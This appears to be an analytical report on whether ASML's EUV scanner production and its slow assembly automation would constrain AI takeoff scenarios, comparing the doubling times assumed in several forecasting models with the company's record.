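An older Innovation Origins article, *ASML puts 25 kilometres of piles under new cleanroom*, reported that each machine took a few weeks to build but about a year and a half to adjust. The whole cycle had fallen to about 22 weeks by 2026, so those figures must describe a much less mature machine. But if adjusting and testing still take most of the time, a robot that only bolts parts together faster would shorten the cycle very little.

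### Why so little is automated

Suppose setting up a robot for one job costs F, including programming, the fixtures that hold the parts and the trials that prove it works. If the robot saves s each time it does the job, it pays for itself after F / s repetitions.

ASML offers EUV assemblers €51,000–57,000 a year before shift allowances, according to ASML's *Assembler/Dismantle technician*. With allowances and the employer's contributions, a technician might cost €80,000 a year, or about €50 an hour. If a job takes four hours per machine, a robot saves €200 each time. If the set-up costs €300,000, the robot needs 1,500 repetitions to break even. (The set-up cost is illustrative.)

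| Machines a year | Example | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | Standard EUV scanners, 2026 | 23 years |
| 110 | Standard EUV scanners, as planned for 2028 | 14 years |
| 327 | All ASML's lithography systems in 2025, if they shared the job | 4.6 years |
| 500 | – | 3 years |
| 200,000 | A large car plant | 3 days |

ASML has released a new standard EUV model about every three years. If each new model needed a new set-up, the robot would pay off only at 500 machines a year or more. Even small changes can be costly. Engineers at the chipmaker Analog Devices programmed a robot in the traditional way to plug in cable connectors, and found that it needed a lot of recalibrating and reprogramming even for a similar connector with a different number of contacts (He, Laufer et al., 2026, *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*).

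A robot breaks even sooner if it can repeat a job within each machine. If the same four-hour job occurs in ten places on each scanner, the robot breaks even after 150 machines, or a little over two years at the 2026 rate. Shared designs have the same effect. ASML wants its standard and high-NA scanners to use a common platform early in the next decade, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and one robot program could then serve both.

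When a toolmaker is sold out, time in an assembly bay is worth far more than wages. An EUV scanner brings in roughly $108 million of gross profit and takes 22 weeks in a bay, so each hour there is worth about $29,000. A robot that cut four hours from the cycle would pay back its set-up cost after about three machines.

That holds only if the job is on the critical path, parts are available to start the next machine sooner, and buyers would go elsewhere rather than wait. The robot also has to be faster than the crew, or work when the crew is absent. ASML's assembler advertisement lists two shifts, from 06:30 to midnight, with one weekend a month, but ASML told WIoT Group that its cleanrooms run 24 hours a day. Both can be true if other teams work or automatic tests run overnight.

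### What toolmakers have automated

Most of the automation at toolmakers and their suppliers is in making parts. Computer-controlled machines polish and coat mirrors for lithography, and suppliers weld gas lines with heads that carry an electrode around the joint at a steady speed. In San Diego, robotic equipment melts, polishes and glues glass to make the tin-droplet nozzle, which has an opening that must be accurate to within 500 atoms. But the head of ASML's optical production in Wilton told Wolff Zatezalo that "the process is not absolute" and that his team relies on skill and experience.

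ASML has used a KUKA industrial robot to move heavy EUV modules on the assembly floor, according to a photo caption reposted by beyondrealtime. Lifting modules is easier to automate than connecting them because the robot can follow much the same path each time.

The most advanced robot that a toolmaker has publicly described is Lam's Dextro, an arm on a mobile base that services etchers in customers' fabs. It fits replacement parts with more than twice the accuracy of manual work, according to Lam's announcement, *Lam Research Introduces the Semiconductor Industry's First Collaborative Robot for Fab Maintenance*, carried by RoboticsTomorrow. It also tightens the precision bolts that seal the vacuum chamber, a job that people get wrong up to 5% of the time. Its arm can lift only 5 kg, according to The Robot Report.

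Robots are better suited to maintenance than to assembly. Fabs own many identical etchers and service each one repeatedly, so a robot can run the same program far more often than it would on an assembly line. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, also expects maintenance robots to help with shortages of skilled workers, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*.

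### What robots could do in 2026

Much recent research is about pushing one part into another. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng et al., 2026), *From Reach to Insert* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) and *ReTac-ACT* (2026) cover fitting rigid parts into tight holes. Other papers, including *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (Kernbach, Bargmann et al., 2026) and *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026), deal with connectors and cables.

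| Study | Task | Success | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Eight insertion tasks the robot had not trained on | 95% | Part already in the gripper, hole position set by hand |
| *ReTac-ACT* | Insertion with 0.1 mm to spare | 80% | Vision and touch; two methods used for comparison managed 15% and 0% |
| Meng and colleagues | Insertion with 0.05 mm to spare | 67% | The tightest of three clearances |
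| Kernbach and colleagues | Plugging in connectors of five shapes | over 90% | Up to 300 human demonstrations |
| *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* | Fitting a ribbon cable into its housing | 84% | 67 of 80 attempts, from start to finish |
| He and colleagues | Gripping and reinserting a fibre-optic connector | 76% | No neighbouring cables, about 100 demonstrations per phase |

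Ma and colleagues' result matters most for toolmaking because it could lower the cost of setting up a new job. They trained a policy only on a simulated six-sided peg, and it worked on eight different real tasks without further training. The robot learned to feel for the hole through force sensors in its fingertips, and it earned most of the reward for pushing down only once the part was lined up. Earlier robots had managed 0.02 mm clearances, but some had to practise on real hardware. If the approach cut the set-up cost in the earlier example from €300,000 to €5,000, the robot would break even after 25 machines, or in under five months at 65 machines a year.

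The conditions were still much easier than those inside a scanner. The gripper always pointed straight down, whereas a technician often has to reach around other parts. Ma and colleagues' robot also scored 20 out of 20 on a standard peg-in-hole benchmark, though the rules allow a person to help with steps other than the insertion.

Flexible parts are harder for robots to handle than rigid ones. In the ribbon-cable tests, the robot lined up the cable in 43 of 50 attempts and completed 49 of 50 insertions once the cable was straight. A scanner is full of cables and hoses, so handling them may limit robots for longer than fitting parts into tight holes will. He et al. tested only the easiest version of their task, partly because a simple two-fingered gripper can't work among tightly packed plugs.

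Suppose a tool has 2,000 connections. A robot that gets 95% of them right leaves 100 for a technician to fix, which would still save a lot of labour if the robot detects its own failures. Undetected faults are more dangerous. If one connection in 1,000 had a hidden fault, only about one tool in seven would have none. At one in 100,000, 98% of tools would have none. Technicians make mistakes too, and toolmakers catch many of them in testing, so a robot only needs to match the crew's rate of hidden faults.

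### Does labour limit output now?

Assembly labour is a small part of what a scanner costs. Of ASML's roughly 44,000 employees, over 16,000 work in research and development and about 10,000 in customer support, which leaves about 18,000 for manufacturing, purchasing, sales and administration. Even if all 18,000 built machines and cost €80,000 each, their pay would total €1.4 billion, or 6% of ASML's 2025 revenue from selling systems. ASML could therefore afford to pay assemblers much more if that would attract enough people.

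Finding and training assemblers is the harder part. The assembler advertisement asks for a vocational diploma in a field like mechanical engineering and hands-on experience in high-tech production or customer service. At ASML's training centre in Veldhoven, about 400 employees a day practise on the same machines customers use, according to AllMind AI's *Q4 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call*. When ASML announced job cuts in early 2026, it said manufacturing would keep growing, according to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026).

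At 30% growth, labour seems to be a constraint, but not the main one. Only 4.1% of ASML's employees left in 2025, so most new hires add to the workforce instead of replacing leavers. ASML's plans for 2027 and 2028 also rely heavily on shortening tests and freeing up bays, which suggests technicians are not the scarcest resource. Its suppliers may be shorter of skilled people than ASML is, but few publish figures.

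At the end of 2025, 52% of ASML's employees had been there for less than five years. If the workforce doubled every year with the same share of people leaving, 52% would have been there for less than one year. Recruits would then lower average productivity by nearly twice as much as in the earlier example of 40% larger crews.

### Would general-purpose robots remove the limit?

The best argument for robots in a takeoff is that toolmakers could copy skills from one robot to another. A new technician takes perhaps 6 to 12 months to train, but once one robot has learned to connect a hose, a toolmaker can load the same software into a thousand others. Robots could also work through the night, and they might be cleaner than technicians, who wear full-body suits because people shed skin and hair. The number of robots is unlikely to be the obstacle, because manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids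 in 2025, nearly as many as the 18,000 staff ASML has outside research and customer support.

Robots still need to be proven clean enough to assemble these tools. Their joints contain grease, and their moving cables rub off particles. Vapours from grease or plastic could settle on an EUV scanner's mirrors and dim them. Fabs already use very clean robots to move wafers, but those robots have few joints and do one job. A humanoid has dozens of joints and would have to lean over open modules worth millions.

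To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a toolmaker needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If the job comes up once per scanner, that would take 46 years at 65 scanners a year. On a mock-up, at one attempt every ten minutes, it would take three weeks. Toolmakers would therefore do most of this testing on mock-ups, which they could build before a takeoff.

Mock-ups won't show whether a connector will work loose after four months, so chipmakers would probably still want to compare the first robot-built tools with ordinary ones, and that comparison can take about eight months. A toolmaker could start with jobs whose results are easy to check, such as tightening bolts, and leave cables until later. It could also redesign modules so that robots can reach the connections. ASML has made a similar change for its service engineers. The visitor in 2019 found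 tidier wiring than on the older scanners, and new doors to a mirror that engineers previously had to take a large part of the machine apart to reach.

Robots would increase output most if suppliers could use them too, because fixed waiting times and the number of bays would limit how much they could add on ASML's own floor.

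## What do takeoff models assume about equipment supply, and do the assumptions fit the record?

Hardly any takeoff model has a variable for chipmaking tools. Most have spending, computing power or factories in general growing at some rate, and implicitly assume that toolmakers keep up. In models of a fully automated economy, output doubles in about a year, while ASML's planned growth of 30% a year would double its output in 2.6 years. Forecasts that count chips fit the record better, and the newest one projects that growth will slow sharply because of EUV.

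### Models in which money buys chips

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates how long AI will take to get from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. In its simplest version, the answer depends on how fast developers can increase the effective computing power of their largest training run:

growth of effective computing power = growth of spending + growth of computing per dollar + growth of software efficiency.

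Chip supply affects the first two terms. Davidson starts from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which each of the three doubles roughly every 2.5 years until spending on a single training run reaches 1% of US GDP. After that, spending grows by only 3% a year. Davidson's best guess is that effective computing power has to rise about 10,000-fold between his two milestones. That takes 11 years at the pace before spending slows and 15 years at the pace after, so stopping nearly all growth in spending lengthens the takeoff by only about a third. Davidson's fuller model also lets rising AI investment and partial automation speed up the takeoff.

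The 2.5-year doubling time and ASML's 2.6 years measure different things, although the figures are close. A developer can double its spending on one training run by renting chips that someone else was using, without any toolmaker having to build anything. But Davidson notes in a footnote that if AI were adding trillions of dollars to the economy, demand could push chip prices back up, by an amount that depends on how quickly chipmakers can expand. Chip supply would then be the key bottleneck on how many AIs the world could run.

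*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, does include a penalty for growing too fast. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, computing hardware, research and other capital. The existing computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete at 30% a year. Let x be the computing power the planner adds in a year, as a share of what already exists. GATE's formula then makes the average cost of each new chip, compared with its normal price,

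((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x),

where a sets the strength of the penalty and χ sets how steeply it rises. Epoch AI uses values of χ above 2, citing supply-chain bottlenecks and the 1.6 to 2.2 years that fabs take to build. The table shows what the formula implies if a is 1, which is only an illustration.

| Yearly growth of computing power | Cost per chip if χ = 3 | Cost per chip if χ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
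| 30% | 1.7 times normal | 2.2 times |
| Doubling | 2.3 times | 3.7 times |
| Quadrupling | 3.6 times | 7.6 times |
| Tenfold | 5.9 times | 16 times |

In the formula, a buyer with enough money can get any growth rate, however high χ is, which poorly describes a year in which ASML is sold out. The formula also ignores how many chips the world produced the year before. Adding 200 units to a stock of 300 costs the same whether chipmakers produced 50 units the year before or 190, although they would have to quadruple their capacity in the first case and barely expand it in the second.

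In an article on lead times, Epoch AI's staff also point out that GATE "dubiously" makes it optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI today, and that such models don't explicitly include delays that money can't shorten. GATE assumes a planner who can foresee the future unless users switch on an optional module for uncertainty, so by default it leaves out toolmakers' fear of a slump.

### Forecasts that count chips

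The *Compute Forecast* published with the AI 2027 takeoff scenario in April 2025 projects that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, doubling every 10 months. The leading AI company's share would also grow by 50% a year, so its computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year, doubling every 7 months.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2026 for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, builds on the same forecasters' work but projects slowing growth. World AI computing power now grows about 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.4-fold, and is forecast to grow 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of limits in EUV lithography. Measured by the electricity the data centres can draw, total computing power would rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031.

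AI computing power can more than double in a year even though the number of standard EUV scanners in use is growing by less than a quarter, because chipmakers can give AI a larger share of their wafers. If AI chips start with a fifth of the most advanced wafers, and output of those wafers grows by 30% a year while AI chip output grows 2.2-fold a year, AI chips would need every such wafer after about three years.

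Growth in total AI computing power also falls gradually towards the growth rate of chip output, just as the number of scanners in use follows shipments. If total computing power grew by 120% this year but AI chip output grew by only 30% a year from then on, the total would grow by 71% next year, then by 54%, 46%, 41% and 38%. Europe 2031 ends with lower growth, of 25%.

A single AI company can postpone the slowdown by taking chips from others. In an analysis of chip ownership, Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI chips. Their share could be much larger within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on total chip production.

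The AI 2027 forecasters released a newer model in December 2025, in which computing power is an input that they project in advance. Their median date for full automation of coding is about five years later in the new model than in the old one. Slower projected growth in the leading project's computing power and staff accounts for about one of those years.

The new model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. One of the forecasters used his judgement to correct for this and make other adjustments. His probability that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in under three years rose from 43% to 60%, partly because he thinks even one year of automated hardware work might make a substantial difference. A year is long enough to improve chip designs or upgrade scanners already in fabs, but a new EUV factory would take about 41 months to reach its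 full production rate.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a simple estimate of how such a slowdown would affect AI's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can finish with a 50% success rate. If AI can't keep accelerating through software alone, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Slowing the growth of computing power from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold a year would then make the time horizon take about three and a half times as long to double. If software alone can sustain a takeoff, this relationship no longer holds, and the supply of tools matters much less in the first years.

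### Models with delays

Forethought ranks chip production as the slowest of its three feedback loops but gives no doubling time for the tools that new fabs would need. The Epoch AI article on lead times gives the most concrete delays, estimating how long a developer has to wait for more computing power at each scale of investment.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
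| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Pay for a major fab upgrade | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Pay for a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's simplified rule is that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait. Investors would rather expand in steps and check the returns from each one than invest everything at once, so longer waits also delay the decision to take the next step. Under this rule, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of around 2030. The delay could be shorter, because Epoch AI considers it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months, and a government in a hurry might pay for the next step before seeing returns from the last one.

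The two-year estimate for a fab upgrade assumes that ASML delivers within 12 to 18 months. With ASML short of capacity through 2028, a chipmaker that ordered a scanner in October 2026 might wait until 2029 to receive it. The estimate for a new fab includes permits and construction but has no separate allowance for a tool shortage. Epoch AI's rule is therefore probably too optimistic about large expansions during a shortage like the present one, even though it is more cautious than the other models.

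Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes a more general argument about delays. Many takeoff models assume that AI improves continuously, and in some of them its capabilities become infinite on a finite date. Ord shows that this can't happen if the time for one trip around the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time, has a minimum above zero, however large the gain from each trip. Only a finite number of trips fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

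A toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the difference. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The faster computers then double the researchers' own speed, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. In the model, speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than a year, growth would settle into a steady exponential, and computers would be 512 times faster after ten years.

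Ord gives examples of loops with very different generation times. Improving the software around an AI model can take seconds, improving the way developers train models takes months, and designing a successor to EUV lithography takes decades. Making more of today's scanners takes less time than designing a successor, but that loop also has a minimum length. ASML aims to build a scanner in about 15 weeks, and a wafer can take six months to pass through a fab. At those speeds, a new scanner's first finished chips would arrive more than nine months after ASML began building it, even if moving and installing it took no time.

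Ord's formula for the doubling time also applies to factories:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(growth per generation).

If each generation of EUV factories takes 41 months and doubles ASML's capacity, the doubling time is 3.4 years.

### An economy that builds itself

The fastest growth rates come from models in which robots do all the work and factories produce more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories could double about once a year. Their estimated productivity gains range from twofold to fourfold. That range alone changes the doubling time by a factor of two, because a factory that produces twice as much can copy itself in half the time.

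*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) tries to derive the rate from government statistics. Input-output tables list what each of 398 American industries buys from the others, and separate tables list the machines and buildings each industry uses. The calculation assumes that robots and computers replace all human workers and that the economy reinvests everything it produces.

A made-up economy with a single industry shows how the calculation works. For every $100 of output, it uses up $50 of materials and spends $8 replacing worn-out equipment, which leaves $42 for new factories. If it takes $70 of factories to produce $100 a year, the economy can grow by 42/70, or 60%, a year. The real calculation finds the one growth rate at which all 398 industries, along with added ones for robots and data centres, can expand together.

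| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories running day and night | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays before new capital is in use | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Each row includes the costs in the rows above it. The rates are continuous, so 0.59 means output grows by about 80% over a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* presents the figures as conservative because they leave out any technical progress beyond the automation.

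Delays slow growth because a fast-growing economy has to start building for the larger economy it will be when the factory opens. If g is the growth rate, a delay of t years multiplies the capital it needs by e^(g·t). In the one-industry example, a six-month delay reduces growth from 0.6 to 0.47 per year, and a two-year delay reduces it to 0.32. Each further month of delay reduces growth by less, because the economy grows more slowly during the wait.

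The full calculation assumes a delay of six months for buildings and other structures and one month for everything else, including EUV scanners. Longer delays change the result less than one might expect. In a version without the extra mining costs, the growth rate falls from 0.79 per year with no delays to 0.46 per year with delays of two years for structures and six months for equipment, which still means doubling every 1.5 years.

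Giving scanners a delay of their own would barely change that rate, because they are a small part of the economy. If EUV factories made up a thousandth of all capital and took 41 months to reach full rate, an economy with a growth rate of 0.59 would need about 7.5 times as much of this capital, which would add less than 1% to total capital.

But that result assumes the economy has already started building all the factories it will need. If it hasn't, it has to wait out the construction delay. At that growth rate, ASML would need to have about 6.5 times the capacity it has today under construction, but its current plan to 2028 adds no new buildings.

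If the other industries grew by 80% a year from the start and EUV output grew by 30%, the economy would be 19 times as large after five years but would make only 3.7 times as many scanners a year. The calculation assumes that every industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, which rules out this imbalance. Either the economy would have to run on about a fifth as many new scanners for its size, or the other industries would have to slow to the toolmakers' growth rate.

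### Would an automated economy run short of chips?

An economy could grow for a while with few new scanners if it needed few chips. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, data centres make up only 0.5% of the fast-growing economy, because one server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers. A server uses about 12 kilowatts, so at that rate the 30 gigawatts of AI data centres that existed at the start of 2026 could in principle replace about 325 million workers, roughly twice the American workforce.

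If an automated economy started at America's size, had all those data centres to itself, and grew 80% a year while its computing power grew 25%, it would run short of chips in a little under two years. This calculation leaves out the chips AI developers would also want for training and research.

The number of chips needed to replace a worker is extremely uncertain, though, because it comes from an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the data centres of early 2026 could replace only a fifth of the American workforce, and chips would be scarce from the start. If it took a tenth as much, it might be years before toolmakers held back the physical economy.

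### The assumptions side by side

The table converts each assumption into a doubling time.

| Source | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | World AI computing power, to the end of 2027 | 10 months |
| Europe 2031 | World AI computing power | 11 months in 2026, 3.1 years by 2031 |
| Epoch AI's lead-time rule | One developer's computing power | about 1.6 years on average until 2035 |
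| Davidson (2023), starting point | Spending on the largest training run | 2.5 years, then 23 |
| *GATE* | World AI computing power | any, at a price |
| Forethought | Chips made by AI and robots | no figure, but each cycle takes years |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robot factories | about 1 year |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | A fully automated economy | 1.2 years |
| Ord | AI capabilities | no figure, but no infinite growth if each cycle has a minimum length |
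| ASML's plan | Standard EUV scanners shipped in a year | 2.6 years |
| ASML's plan, 2025–2028 | Standard EUV scanners in use | 3.3 years |

Including the speed of the machines raises ASML's planned increase for 2027 from 30% to about 45%, a pace that would double capacity in 1.9 years. That is still much slower than the 1.2-year doubling in the input-output calculation, and machine speeds may not improve this much every year.

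The gap exists mainly because models of the whole economy use averages. *The AI Industrial Explosion* has detailed data on what each industry buys, but it takes the amount of capital each one needs from broader groups of industries. It therefore assumes that a company making lithography tools needs about as much capital as an average machinery maker. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, so it leaves out American fabs' imports of EUV scanners from the Netherlands. A rougher version for other countries puts the Netherlands' maximum growth rate at 0.64 per year, a doubling time of 1.1 years, which is faster than the American rate on the same measure. The estimate is this high even though ASML is based there, because scanners have little effect on a national average.

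Free labour also matters less to a toolmaker than to most companies, because assembly pay is at most about 6% of ASML's system sales revenue. The automated-economy models also take designs and suppliers as given. For scanner output to double every 1.2 years, Zeiss would have to double its output of mirrors at that pace, and so would whoever builds Zeiss's measuring machines. The statistics don't show that only one company knows how to do this work. In the models, an industry can grow by getting more steel and electronics, but Zeiss would also have to pass on skills that took it decades to build up.

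Finally, the 1.2 years applies to an economy that has already reorganised, while ASML's 2.6 years applies to growth from today's factories. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today and 17.1% in the fast-growing version, a shift that *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports would take several years.

The record is much better evidence about the first three or four years of a takeoff, before new EUV factories could reach full rate, than about later years. The one-year doubling times fit the record worst in those early years. The record can't rule out faster growth after that, because it comes from companies that relied on human workers, feared slumps and earned enough without doubling every year. Output of complicated products can sometimes grow quickly, as American fighter plane output did in the Second World War, at 180% a year.

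### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasts of spending on AI have been far too low. In Cotra's forecast, spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on computing power more than doubled, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. The two forms of spending differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. When other forecasters later reran Davidson's model with newer data on computing power and software, its median date for human-level AI moved from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

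AI 2027's forecast of the world's AI computing power has been much more accurate so far. It assumed growth of 2.25-fold a year, and Europe 2031 puts the present rate at about 2.2-fold. This is a weak test of its assumptions about tools, since chipmakers could meet much of the demand by switching wafers to AI. A stronger test will come when they have no more wafers to switch. AI 2027 projected 435 gigawatts of AI computing power by 2030, while Europe 2031 now projects about 370 by 2031.

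Forecasts of EUV output have recently been too cautious. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in 2026 that ASML would make about 100 EUV tools a year by 2030. By July, ASML was investigating whether it could make 110 standard machines in 2028, and by October it was looking for ways to make more.

Europe 2031 assumed, based on an estimate by Patel, that the world would have around 700 EUV machines by 2031. ASML had sold roughly 300 standard machines by the end of 2025. If it ships 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028, the total will reach about 780 by the end of 2030. If shipments instead keep growing 30% a year, the total will be nearly 890.

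The computing forecast would change less than those totals suggest. Europe 2031 calculates that 700 EUV scanners could print enough chips for 780–870 gigawatts of AI computing power between 2026 and 2031 if they printed nothing else. Its forecast is less than half of that, because other products also use EUV and because memory and chip packaging could run short first. Another 80 scanners would help only if the supply of memory and packaging kept up.

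Patel's estimate was also a forecast of output, while ASML's 110 is still a target. If that target slipped by two years, as the 2022 plan has, ASML would reach 110 machines in 2030, close to what Patel expected. It would have sold about 730 in total by the end of that year.
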